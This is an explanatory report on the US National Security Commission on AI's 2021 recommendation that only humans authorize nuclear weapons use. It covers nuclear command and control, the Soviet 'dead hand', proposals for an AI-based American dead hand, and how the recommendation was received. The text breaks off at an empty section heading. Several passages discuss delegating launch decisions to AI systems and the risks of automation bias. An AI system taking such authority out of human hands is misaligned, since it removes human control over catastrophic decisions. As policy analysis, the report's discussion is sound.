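# The National Security Commission on AI's 2021 recommendation on human control of nuclear use

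## What was the Commission, and who can order the use of US nuclear weapons?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, or the Commission) was a temporary body that advised the US President and Congress on what artificial intelligence meant for national security. It began work in spring 2019 and published its final report in March 2021. Most of its recommendations dealt with research funding, technical talent and military modernization. In one, the Commission asked the government to state publicly, including in its next major review of nuclear policy, that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

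Officials call the use of a nuclear weapon "nuclear employment", and authorization is the decision to permit it. How much the proposed statement would add depends on how the United States already made that decision and how much weight the Commission's recommendations carried.

### An advisory body

Congress created the Commission in section 1051 of the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), one of the yearly laws that authorize US military programs. President Trump signed it on August 13, 2018. NSCAI's *Final Report* summarizes the Commission's task as recommending ways to advance AI and related technologies for US security and defense needs. Congress required it to cover subjects including competitiveness, investment in research, the workforce, ethics and data standards.

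The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, quotes one item on the list, which required the Commission to study the risks of American and foreign advances in the military use of AI, including the law of armed conflict and "escalation dynamics". Escalation dynamics are the ways a conflict can grow more violent, sometimes without either side wanting it to. The item does not mention nuclear weapons, but it is hard to study escalation between the United States, Russia and China without considering them.

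The Commission had 15 members. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive and chairman of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. According to NSCAI's published member list, Democrats and Republicans on congressional committees nominated 12 of the members. Defense Secretary James Mattis nominated two more and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross one. The members included Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Steve Chien of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Jason Matheny of Georgetown University.

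Nuclear policy was a small part of the Commission's work. In NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the chairs introduced 66 recommendations under eight key ideas, and none of the eight was about nuclear weapons. A columnist for The Cipher Brief, writing about the draft final report, called the nuclear recommendation one of the most dramatic in it but told readers not to treat it as the main message.

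The Commission was legally a federal advisory committee, so it could make recommendations but could not bind the President, the Defense Department or Congress. To make its recommendations easier to adopt, it supplied draft legislation and draft executive orders. NSCAI reported that Congress had already put a number of its earlier proposals into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. The commissioners approved the 756-page final report by vote. Two members abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest, but neither chapter contained the nuclear recommendation. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report on how to maintain* described the next step as selling the ideas to people in power.

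### From a warning to a launch

The US President has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for members of Congress, traces this authority to the President's constitutional role as Commander in Chief. The President can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and so the President's principal military adviser, wrote in a 2021 memorandum that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the "chain of command". Officers must not carry out an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

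The President exercises this authority through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of an attack, support the decision and carry orders to the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. These systems must meet a standard that Cortino and Murphy (2026) call "always/never" in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. A launch order from the President must always get through, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without the President's authority. These requirements are in tension because most measures that make an unauthorized launch harder also give an authorized launch more ways to fail.

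The chain is easiest to follow in the case its designers worried about most, a surprise missile attack.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars, at sites including Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, then track it in mid-flight. The military wants both kinds of evidence before it trusts a warning, because a fault or natural event that causes a false reading from an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause a matching one from a radar at the same time. It calls this practice dual phenomenology.

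The next step is assessment, which the Department of Defense describes in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020*. Staff combine the sensor data with intelligence. Automated displays show the event, and operators confirm it by talking to the sensor sites. The commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, then judges whether the warning of an attack on North America is valid, so a person has to evaluate the data before the President hears of it.

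The President receives the assessment in an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders, who explain what seems to be coming and the President's options. A military aide who stays close to the President carries a case, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The President can pick one of these plans or, if there is time, ask for another from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of the long-range nuclear forces.

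A President warned of a nuclear attack may have very little time to decide how to respond. A missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the American coast perhaps half that. Detection, assessment and launch procedures take up some of that time, and some analysts estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes to decide. That estimate applies only if the President wants to launch before the incoming warheads land. The Congressional Research Service notes that a President could also wait, because US missiles on submarines might survive the attack. The United States has also never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and a President considering first use in a long crisis would not face a 30-minute deadline.

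Once the President has chosen, the military has to confirm who is giving the order. The President reads out personal codes, reportedly from a card known as the "biscuit". The Secretary of Defense might help confirm the President's identity, but the Congressional Research Service (2020) noted that an officer in the Pentagon's command center could do this instead. This check only confirms identity and doesn't give anyone else a vote on the order.

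The order then goes to the Pentagon and STRATCOM. Cortino and Murphy describe how STRATCOM's operations center in Nebraska sends emergency action messages to missile silos, bombers and submarines. If an attack has destroyed the centers on the ground, aircraft can take over. One of them, the E-6B, relays orders to submarines and can also launch land-based Minuteman III missiles.

Crews in underground launch control centers, on submarines and aboard bombers carry out the last step. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-72* (2020), the military's manual on nuclear operations, describes two safeguards that limit what a rogue individual could do. At least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon, and a lock called a permissive action link prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code.

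Authorization is one step in a long process. People act at many other steps, and the President depends on information from them and their machines.

### Where machines already do part of the work

The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, which was in force when the Commission reported, lists five functions of NC3. Some are much more automated than others.

1. **Detection, warning and attack characterization** (working out what sort of attack is under way). This is the most automated of the five. Satellites and radars watch without pause, and operators see the result on automated displays, which they then confirm by voice.
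2. **Nuclear planning.** Computers do much of the calculation. STRATCOM keeps computer models for nuclear targeting, and engineers use numerical models to estimate how a given building or bunker would respond to a blast. Military staffs still nominate and select the targets.
3. **Decision-making conferencing.** Here machines mostly connect people. The 2018 review did promise new technology for displaying information and analyzing data in support of the President's decision.
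4. **Receiving presidential orders.** Encryption devices, satellites and relay aircraft protect and carry the message. The decision in it comes from the President.
5. **Enabling the management and direction of forces.** Electronic monitoring and coded locks guard against unauthorized use, and crews carry out the orders.

Little of this automation needs to involve AI in the modern sense. In 2018 the department described the system as a legacy of the Cold War that had gone almost three decades without a comprehensive update. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI to enter the system mainly through warning and decision support, and secondarily through targeting. They infer this from STRATCOM's stated priorities and from hints in official documents, so it is a reasonable forecast rather than a record of what the military has installed.

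The boundary of the nuclear system is also unclear. Hersman, Brewer and Claeys (2020) observe in *NC3* that nearly every asset the 2018 review mentions also serves conventional operations, except the equipment that controls the delivery systems themselves. A tool the military buys for ordinary missile warning could therefore end up informing a nuclear decision even if nobody intended to automate one.

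### What a Nuclear Posture Review can and cannot do

The Commission wanted its statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review (NPR). The Congressional Research Service defines NPRs as the executive branch's periodic assessments of nuclear weapons policy, and cites those of 2010, 2018 and 2022. The Defense Department leads the work. According to the announcement in DEFTECH's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), President Trump directed Secretary Mattis to begin that review a week after Trump took office, and the department released it about a year later with the Departments of State and Energy.

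An NPR guides programs and later planning documents inside the government. It is also one of the main ways the United States communicates its declaratory policy, meaning what a state says publicly about when and how it would use nuclear weapons. The 2022 edition, for example, repeats a promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none and that comply with their obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also rejects a no-first-use pledge. Foreign governments read such passages closely for signs of what the United States might do in a crisis.

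But an NPR is neither a law nor an order to the forces. The Department of Defense lists it in the handbook among "other strategy and posture documents", separately from the presidential directives and the guidance from the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs that govern nuclear planning. A sentence in an NPR can reflect what those documents require, or lead officials to change them, but it cannot replace them.

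A new administration can also replace it. The 2018 review kept the B83-1, a nuclear gravity bomb, in service past its planned retirement date. Four years later the Biden administration used its own review to retire the bomb, as the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) records, and to cancel a nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile. An administration could drop a line about human control just as easily, though doing so might cause more political damage, since other governments would notice and ask why.

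### What "existing policy" was in 2021

The Commission presented its proposal as an affirmation of existing policy, and public documents of the time support that description on the central point. According to the 2020 handbook, the decision to employ nuclear weapons "requires the explicit authorization of the President". The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in their manual of the same year, "Only the President can authorize the use of nuclear weapons."

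Both sentences name the person who decides, and neither mentions AI or machines. The handbook's sentence comes in a passage about how advisers brief the President in a crisis, and is evidently meant to place the decision with the President rather than a general or a cabinet secretary. It implies that only a human can authorize nuclear use, but only because the President is human. It doesn't limit how far software may shape the warning that reaches the President, or how much of the launch procedure may run automatically after the order is given.

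Even the word "only" needs qualifying. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2020 that a President could delegate the authority to others in the chain of command, which officials thought necessary during the Cold War in case an attack killed the President or cut off communications. Those delegates would have been military officers or civilian officials. The handbook's sentence doesn't cover delegation, so it leaves open whether a President could hand the decision to a machine in advance.

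## What exactly did the Commission recommend, and why did it seem cheap?

The 2020 handbook left open whether a President could hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine in advance. The statement proposed by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence would have ruled that out. It was the first of five recommendations in chapter 4 of the Commission's final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The chapter deals mostly with conventional weapons. The other four recommendations were to discuss AI and crisis stability (when neither side in a crisis sees an advantage in striking first or fears that the other will) with Russia and China, develop common standards with allies, research ways to verify arms control agreements, and research ways to keep autonomous weapons from spreading.

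### What the Commission asked for

The Commission wanted the United States to publicly declare that "decisions to authorize nuclear weapons employment must only be made by humans", not by AI-enabled or autonomous systems, and to repeat this in the next Nuclear Posture Review. The United States should then "actively press Russia and China", along with the other nuclear-armed states, to issue similar statements. A columnist for The Cipher Brief listed the others as the United Kingdom, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The Commission feared that a state might let AI authorize the use of its main strategic weapons and so start a nuclear war that nobody intended.

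The Commission cited the handbook's sentence about the President's explicit authorization as evidence that this was already US policy. The Commission's own wording refers to humans in general and excludes machines, so a President could still delegate launch authority to a general but not to software. The proposal therefore did slightly more than "affirm existing policy."

The wording also covers only authorization. Elsewhere in the chapter, the Commission argued that, for weapons in general, once a human has authorized an attack on a target, later steps can run autonomously and the human is still accountable. It did not discuss whether this should hold for a nuclear launch, but nothing in the recommendation forbids autonomous steps after a launch is authorized. Some later descriptions of the principle are broader. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025)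 describes a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in either the authorization or the execution of a launch.

Robert Work, the vice chair, gave a looser version of the recommendation in Congress on March 12, 2021. According to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Representative Ro Khanna asked how people would keep control of defense decisions. Work replied that the Commission wanted a declaration that machines would never have the authority "to order a preemptive nuclear strike". Taken alone, this phrase would leave out retaliation, which a state would be most likely to automate. But Work then said that the use of nuclear weapons "should be off the table", and the written recommendation applies to any use, so the narrower phrase was probably a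 slip.

In its recommendation on talks with Russia and China, the Commission also suggested that the three countries could agree to build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems. These would stop a conflict from escalating automatically in certain situations, including the use of nuclear weapons, unless a human intervened. The Commission did not explain how a tripwire would work or how one country could check that another had installed it.

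### Where the Commission still wanted AI

Endnote 22 limits the recommendation's scope. In it, the Commission wrote that AI "should assist in some aspects of the nuclear command and control apparatus", and gave as examples early warning, early detection of launches, and "multi-sensor fusion" (combining readings from different instruments).

The Commission hoped that sensor fusion would confirm detections by a single sensor and might eliminate false ones. The military already checks infrared warnings against radar, and the proposal in the endnote would give it better tools for doing so.

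By using the word "should" in the endnote, the Commission endorsed AI in nuclear warning rather than just conceding that some would be introduced. The endnote's examples are not an exhaustive list. It does not mention software that would draft options for the President or recommend one of them, and a government could read the text as allowing both.

This probably made the recommendation easier for the Defense Department to accept, because the department could make the statement without removing any tools from its plans to modernize NC3. Defense hawks still favor keeping humans in charge of launch decisions while using AI for other tasks. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, judged that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good, but wanted the department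 to use AI and large language models to understand how a conflict might escalate.

### The pressure campaign

The Commission thought Russia and China might refuse. It cited reports that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" to automate launch authorization. It also noted that Chinese participants in Track II dialogues (unofficial talks between experts and former officials) had hesitated to say China would make such a commitment. If neither country agreed, the Commission wanted the United States to "mount a strong international pressure campaign" condemning the decision and presenting the two countries as unwilling to commit to responsible military uses of AI.

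Many readers probably missed this part. It is on page 99 of the full report, but the Commission's web summary of the chapter leaves it out, along with the lines about the dead hand and the Track II talks. The *Joint Written Testimony* that Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) submitted for the March 12 hearing also mentions only seeking similar commitments. These omissions may only reflect the need to keep summaries short, but anyone who read just the short versions would not have learned that the offer came with a penalty for refusing it.

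The web summary keeps some of this reasoning in an endnote. The Commission conceded there that a political agreement would probably not sway a government that trusted machines more than people to carry out launch orders. It still thought the offer worthwhile, because a refusal would draw attention to "irresponsible and dangerous behavior". On this view, Washington gains something whether Moscow and Beijing accept or refuse.

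The campaign has two problems that the Commission did not discuss. First, a government that wants to avoid condemnation can make the statement and ignore it, since nobody can check whether it complies. The harder Washington pushes, the less a signature reveals about what the signer intends. Second, publicly shaming China over nuclear command could get in the way of the Commission's next recommendation, a regular US-China security dialogue. By the Commission's account, Beijing had resisted such a dialogue for nearly a decade and was only now showing interest in formal talks about military AI.

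### Why the step looked cheap

Arms control usually asks a government to give up something it has or wants. It is hard to find anything of that kind here.

The principle was more than 70 years old. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the President's sole authority to NSC-30, a 1948 National Security Council paper that left the decision to use atomic weapons in war to "the Chief Executive". Several administrations had reaffirmed the principle since, so the Biden administration would not have to settle any new question about who decides on nuclear use.

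The Commission also didn't name any US program that would have to stop. Even people who wanted much more AI in nuclear command could accept the limit. In the *PONI Live Debate* at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, one speaker argued for AI across nearly all of NC3, admitting to exaggerating a little for the sake of the debate. The speaker still made an exception for automated authority to release nuclear weapons without human oversight. One debater can't speak for the whole defense establishment, but this exception suggests that the pledge asked its likely opponents to give up little that they wanted.

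The recommendation also required little procedure. The Commission asked for a public statement and a sentence in a review that the Defense Department was expected to write anyway. A treaty would have needed negotiators, inspectors and the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Unlike other parts of the report, chapter 4 has no separate "Blueprint for Action" of implementation steps. The Commission explained that it had put the necessary detail in the chapter itself because the subject was so important, but there was little to add about the nuclear statement.

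In return, the Commission expected the statement to show "a practical U.S. commitment" to using AI responsibly and to make rivals less afraid that an American AI system might launch a surprise attack. The statement might also encourage rivals to make pledges of their own. The Commission wrote that efforts to reduce the risks of military AI "should and must be led by the United States". The United States was about to refuse a ban on autonomous weapons and needed some restraint it could point to, and this one was available immediately. The Commission did not give that as a motive, but the two positions appear a few pages apart.

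"Low-cost norm leadership" is a fair label for this reasoning, but the Commission did not use it. Neither "low-cost" nor "norm leadership" appears in the chapter, and none of the four commissioners at the March 12 hearing called the step cheap. The Commission came closest when it called human authorization a norm that is "widely accepted in the United States".

The commitment would still constrain the United States slightly, because a public promise is harder to drop than an unstated practice. If warning times became much shorter, or an enemy found a reliable way to kill the President and every successor at once, a future administration might want a system that could retaliate automatically, and it would have to break the promise to have one. The Commission recognized that other governments might have reasons to hand launch authority to machines, but it did not consider whether the United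 States might one day have them too.

Another, less flattering explanation for why the pledge seemed easy to make is that it may forbid something no government was going to do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is ever likely to delegate a nuclear launch to machines, and that the more serious danger is AI making humans more likely to start a war, for example through miscalculation or the speed of machines. The Commission could answer that it didn't share this confidence about Russia, and that a government that would never automate a launch still benefits if its rivals believe it never would.

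### The treaty the Commission rejected

Just before the nuclear recommendation, the Commission explained why the United States should not join a global treaty banning autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments had been discussing such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and still had no agreed definition. The Commission also thought compliance would be impossible to verify. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends largely on its software, so inspectors would need short-notice access to the code in other countries' weapons, which few states would allow.

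The Commission also argued that Russia's and China's commitments "likely would be empty ones", so a ban would put pressure mainly on countries that obey international law, including the United States and its allies. It might also divide the allies, since forces that had given up autonomous weapons would find it harder to fight beside forces that used them.

Two pages later, the Commission asked the same two governments for a nuclear promise that it admitted nobody could verify. If they can't be trusted to keep a promise about autonomous weapons, it's fair to ask why a nuclear promise from them would be worth having.

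The Commission wrote that rejecting a ban did not rule out "other agreements or policies to address strategic risks", and that it might support regulating particular technologies once such an agreement could be verified. As worded, the sentence makes verification a condition for the regulation but not for the other agreements. This makes the two positions compatible on paper, but it gives no reason why verification should matter in one case and not in the other.

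A better reply is that the United States would lose much less if others cheated on a promise about nuclear launches than if they cheated on a ban on autonomous weapons. If it obeyed such a ban while Russia and China secretly broke it, American forces would lack weapons that the Commission considered very valuable and would face enemies who had them. If Russia promised human control over nuclear launches and secretly automated them, the United States would have given up nothing it wanted, because it meant to keep a human in charge of its own nuclear weapons whatever Russia did. It would be in more danger than if Russia had kept its promise, but in no more danger than if nobody had made one, provided it had not relaxed its guard because of the promise.

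Verification protects a country from being the only one that complies, and a country needs that protection only if complying means giving something up. The Commission did not put the argument this way, but it is the most convincing way to reconcile the two positions, and I think it succeeds for the American statement.

It does less for the promises the Commission wanted from Russia and China. Borrowing the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, the Commission hoped that each country would feel less need to automate once it was confident that the others had not. But Washington would gain little confidence from a promise it expects to be empty.

 

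The argument also applies beyond nuclear weapons, though the Commission did not take it that far. If an unverifiable promise is harmless whenever it gives up nothing Washington wants, the United States could make similar promises about conventional weapons it does not want to build. The two cases in chapter 4 therefore differ less because of verification than because the United States wanted autonomous weapons and did not want automated nuclear launches.

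### How people received it in 2021

The Commission's refusal to support a weapons ban drew most of the attention. The BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats* opened with it and quoted Noel Sharkey of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, who called the report "shocking and frightening". The article gave the nuclear recommendation two sentences. Dastin and Dave gave it one sentence in *US commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*, their Reuters article on the January draft.

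Such brief treatment made the recommendation easy to misread. Gizmodo Australia, drawing on the Reuters story, reported that the panel had ruled out giving AI "any involvement in the decision" to launch a nuclear weapon. The final report is much more permissive. Endnote 22 endorses using software to tell the President's advisers whether a missile is real, which is involvement in the decision.

Arms control specialists disliked much of the report but welcomed its concern about escalation. Klare (2021) wrote *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* for the Arms Control Association, a group that promotes arms control agreements. Klare saw a "distinct Cold War character" in the Commission's description of competition with China, and contrasted its defense of autonomous weapons with the doubts of human rights and arms control groups. On nuclear weapons, Klare reported that experts convened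 by the association had urged the Commission in November 2020 to keep humans in control of every nuclear decision, and that the Commission had adopted all their recommendations "in one form or another". The association had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though Klare was critical of the rest of the report.

*Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons*, a March 2021 Just Security commentary presenting the views of the International Committee of the Red Cross, dealt with the nuclear recommendation briefly, remarking that "Almost everyone agrees on this". From the Red Cross's point of view, the Commission had chosen the easiest limit to agree on, and it wanted to know what other limits governments would accept. It proposed restricting the types of autonomous weapons and the situations in which armies use them, and requiring that people be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off.

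The columnist for The Cipher Brief had advised treating the nuclear proposal as the report's main message, but few commentators did. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* complained that the national media had paid "scant attention" to the report as a whole. It attacked the Commission at length for encouraging an arms race with China and never mentioned the nuclear recommendation.

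That August, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, supported the general idea. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, NTI urged nuclear-armed states to make public statements about the role of human operators, about limits on AI in their nuclear systems, or both. Limits on AI throughout a nuclear system would be a larger concession than the Commission had proposed, since they could restrict the warning and sensor software that endnote 22 protects.

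The subject barely came up in Congress. The House Armed Services Committee transcript covers two and a half hours, mostly about recruiting technical talent, 5G networks and competition with China. Work's reply to Khanna was the only time a witness discussed nuclear weapons aloud, and no member questioned the recommendation. James Langevin, who was chairing, responded that other countries might "do things very differently", and that the United States would have to engage with them.

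## Where did the idea come from?

The idea of promising never to automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons came partly from the history of the "dead hand", a system meant to make retaliation possible after an attack has killed a country's leaders. The Soviet Union built one, called Perimeter. Russia, with its dead hand, was the only example the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave of a country that might have let a machine authorize a nuclear launch. The idea also came partly from a newer argument among American specialists over whether the United States should have a dead hand too.

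### How automatic was Perimeter?

Much of what the public knows about Perimeter comes from David Hoffman, a Washington Post journalist, and Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system and written about it in his own book. Hoffman described Perimeter in *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the end of the Cold War arms race, and relied heavily on Yarynich.

By the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could hit Moscow so quickly that nobody would be left to order a response. The military put Perimeter on duty in 1985 to deal with this problem.

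In Hoffman's account, the process began with the leaders, who could give permission in advance if they thought an attack might be coming. This passed responsibility to a few duty officers in a hardened bunker deep underground, but did not launch anything by itself. The officers then waited to see whether they had lost all contact with the leadership and whether seismic and other sensors showed nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they had permission, had lost contact and had detected explosions, they were to fire a set of command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the missiles that had survived.

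Machines detected the explosions and carried the order to the missiles, but people gave the permission, and people in the bunker decided whether to fire the command rockets. According to Hoffman, Soviet officials had considered and rejected a fully automatic version with nobody in the bunker. Yarynich even thought the duty officers might refuse to launch, since an officer who felt the bombs landing might see no point in destroying the other half of the world as well.

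In the early 1990s, however, American researchers interviewed former Soviet officials who gave conflicting accounts, and at least one described a system that sensors could trigger without human action. Russia has not published the design, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Yarynich's account deserves more weight than most because he worked on the system, but one engineer may not have known about every version of it.

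The better evidence suggests that the Commission overstated its case. Perimeter, its best-known example of what it wanted to prevent, automated much of the warning and the transmission of orders, but probably not the authorization. A government could run the system Hoffman describes and still truthfully make the pledge the Commission proposed, because humans would authorize every launch.

The Commission cited neither Hoffman nor Yarynich. Its only source for the dead hand was a 2018 article by Michael Peck in The National Interest, a foreign policy magazine. The article's title said the weapon "is Back", yet the Commission wrote that Russia had "previously" installed it. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, had said publicly in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. So the Commission probably made the system sound more automatic than it was, and also as if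 it were no longer in use.

Yarynich also argued that Perimeter made war less likely, a point the Commission did not address. Leaders who get an uncertain warning of attack have a reason to launch at once, before incoming missiles destroy their own. If they trust that retaliation will happen anyway, they can wait to find out whether the warning is real. This argument depends on the system never mistaking an earthquake or an accident for a nuclear strike while communications are down, and it is easier to accept when officers in the bunker can doubt the sensors.

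### Whether America needed a dead hand

Perimeter had long been known about by 2018, when progress in machine learning gave people a reason to return to it. That year Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military, published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* They had held workshops where they asked specialists in nuclear security and AI to think ahead to 2040.

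Geist and Lohn worried less about a computer starting a war by itself than about AI helping countries find each other's mobile missile launchers and submarines. A country counts on these weapons to survive an attack and strike back. If it thinks an enemy can find them, it may feel pressure to use them early in a crisis. Geist and Lohn also warned that governments might adopt AI before it was ready, or that an enemy might deceive it. But some of their experts thought that better information could calm a crisis.

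Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, was working at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, when he published *Army of None* in 2018. The book opens with the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in September 1983 received a satellite warning that the United States had launched missiles. Petrov correctly judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. Scharre pointed out that a machine in Petrov's position would have followed its programming. The Commission cited *Army of None* twice in its chapter on autonomous weapons, though for other points.

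In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued the opposite case in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an essay for the website War on the Rocks. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack, select a response that leaders had decided on beforehand, and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin, who both worked in military research and education, thought hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would soon leave a President too little time to understand an attack, choose a response and get the order out. They considered other remedies and judged them inadequate.

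In Lowther and McGiffin's system, a President would hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine in advance, a possibility that US policy documents had left open. Software would have to judge on the day whether the attack was real and whether the chosen response fitted it, even though Lowther and McGiffin could say that a human had already made the choice.

The best-known official answer came the next month from Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office the Pentagon had set up to spread AI through the armed forces. At a conference at Georgetown University, he rejected the idea of an American dead hand outright. He wanted more AI almost everywhere else in the department, but not in nuclear command and control, where he said the decision had to stay with a human. His view carried some weight because his job was to promote the technology.

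General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, had expressed such doubts before Shanahan. In 2016 he told Congress that he preferred to keep a person aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly for nuclear missions. In November 2019, Breaking Defense's *DoD Should Consider Truly Autonomous Weapons* reported that some commanders were publicly reluctant to trust AI, especially for anything nuclear.

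*A Stable Nuclear Future?*, published in December 2019 by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, with Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, may help explain why officers who liked AI drew the line there. It argues that countries are more likely to accept risky kinds of automation when they fear that their ability to retaliate will not survive an attack. That would explain Perimeter, and also why most American officers saw no need for such a system, since US missile submarines are very hard to find. At a March 2021 event, recorded in CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Horowitz said that the generals' caution reflected both doubts about the technology and trust in the forces the country already had.

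*A Stable Nuclear Future?* said that autonomous systems could make nuclear operations more reliable, prevent accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. The Commission later took a similarly mixed position. It ruled out letting machines authorize a launch but recommended them for early warning, and it said much less about automation bias in the nuclear case.

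In January 2021, CNAS published another paper by Horowitz and Scharre, *AI and International Stability*, which turned the analysis into a list of confidence-building measures governments could take. These are voluntary steps, often impossible to verify, that make one state less likely to misread another's intentions. Two of the measures dealt with nuclear weapons. States could promise strict human control over launch decisions, and they could agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles.

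The Commission recommended a version of the promise on launch decisions but left out the one on uncrewed vehicles, without explaining why. Russia would have been less likely to accept a ban on uncrewed nuclear vehicles, because it was developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo with no crew. The ban would also have been a new rule for the United States, whereas the Commission could present human authorization as existing policy.

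### The Commission's earlier papers

The Commission's final report cites *AI and International Stability* in support of a proposed "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on a 1972 deal that set rules for encounters between American and Soviet warships. It doesn't cite the paper for the nuclear pledge, so the footnotes don't show where that recommendation came from. The Commission's earlier publications help narrow down when it appeared.

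NSCAI's *Interim Report* (November 2019) described nuclear danger much as Geist and Lohn had, and cited them. AI might make it possible to track and target military assets that had previously been safe, which could push states toward more aggressive postures or even give them a reason to strike first. In an endnote, the Commission acknowledged that experts disagreed about the extent of these effects. It also said it was considering talks with China and Russia on AI safety and strategic stability.

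The document's passages on strategic stability and diplomacy did not propose a pledge about who may authorize a nuclear launch. The Commission was still undecided about autonomous weapons in general, and said it wanted to hear different sides before trying to reach a consensus. Breaking Defense noticed that the document never used the phrase "human in the loop", which Pentagon officials liked to use at the time.

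The Commission's main nuclear worry changed between its interim and final reports. In 2019, it worried that AI would expose a country's hidden missiles. The table of strategic risks in the final chapter omits that danger and lists first the risk that states could let AI authorize the use of their most important weapons. If Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green were right, the two dangers are connected, because the country most likely to automate its launches is one that fears for its missiles. The pledge addresses automated launch without making countries less afraid for their missiles.

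The Commission then published recommendations in batches during 2020. None of the summaries includes the nuclear one:

| Document | What it covered | Nuclear pledge? |
|---|---|---|
| First-quarter memo, March 2020 | Research funding, Pentagon organization, workforce, chips and 5G, allies, ethics, plus a classified annex on threats | None in the public summary |
| Second-quarter memo, July 2020 | Military research, military applications, workforce, export controls, State Department reform, ethics | None among the six areas in its opening letter |
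| Third-quarter memo and second interim report, October 2020 | 66 recommendations on research, defense, talent, technology and partnerships | None in the summary of recommendations |
| Draft final report, January 2021 | The whole report | Yes |

The classified annex is a possible exception. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) explained that the Commission's work on threats from foreign states and other groups drew on secret information, so the Commission would send the resulting recommendations to Congress and the executive branch privately. These could have included a proposal about Russian or Chinese launch systems, but nothing public suggests that they did, and it would be odd to classify a recommendation to make a public statement.

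NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* dealt with diplomacy mostly as a matter of organization, proposing that the State Department create a new bureau and a senior council for emerging technology. In October, NSCAI focused on allies and friendly countries, proposing closer AI cooperation with NATO, India, the European Union and others. It mentioned working with competitors on subjects such as disease monitoring, but the summary includes nothing about nuclear talks with Moscow or Beijing.

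The memos don't mention the pledge, but that is weak evidence that the commissioners thought of it only after October 2020. The Commission said in March 2020 that it would release recommendations as it became confident in them, and that the early ones were meant to inform budgets and legislation then under discussion. A public statement on nuclear weapons needed no money or new law, so the Commission had little reason to release it early.

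The Arms Control Association's experts appealed to the Commission in November 2020, and two months later the recommendation was in the draft. The Commission may have listened to the association, as the association later suggested, but the timing fits equally well with commissioners who had already made up their minds and were pleased that outsiders agreed.

### What changed between the draft and the final report

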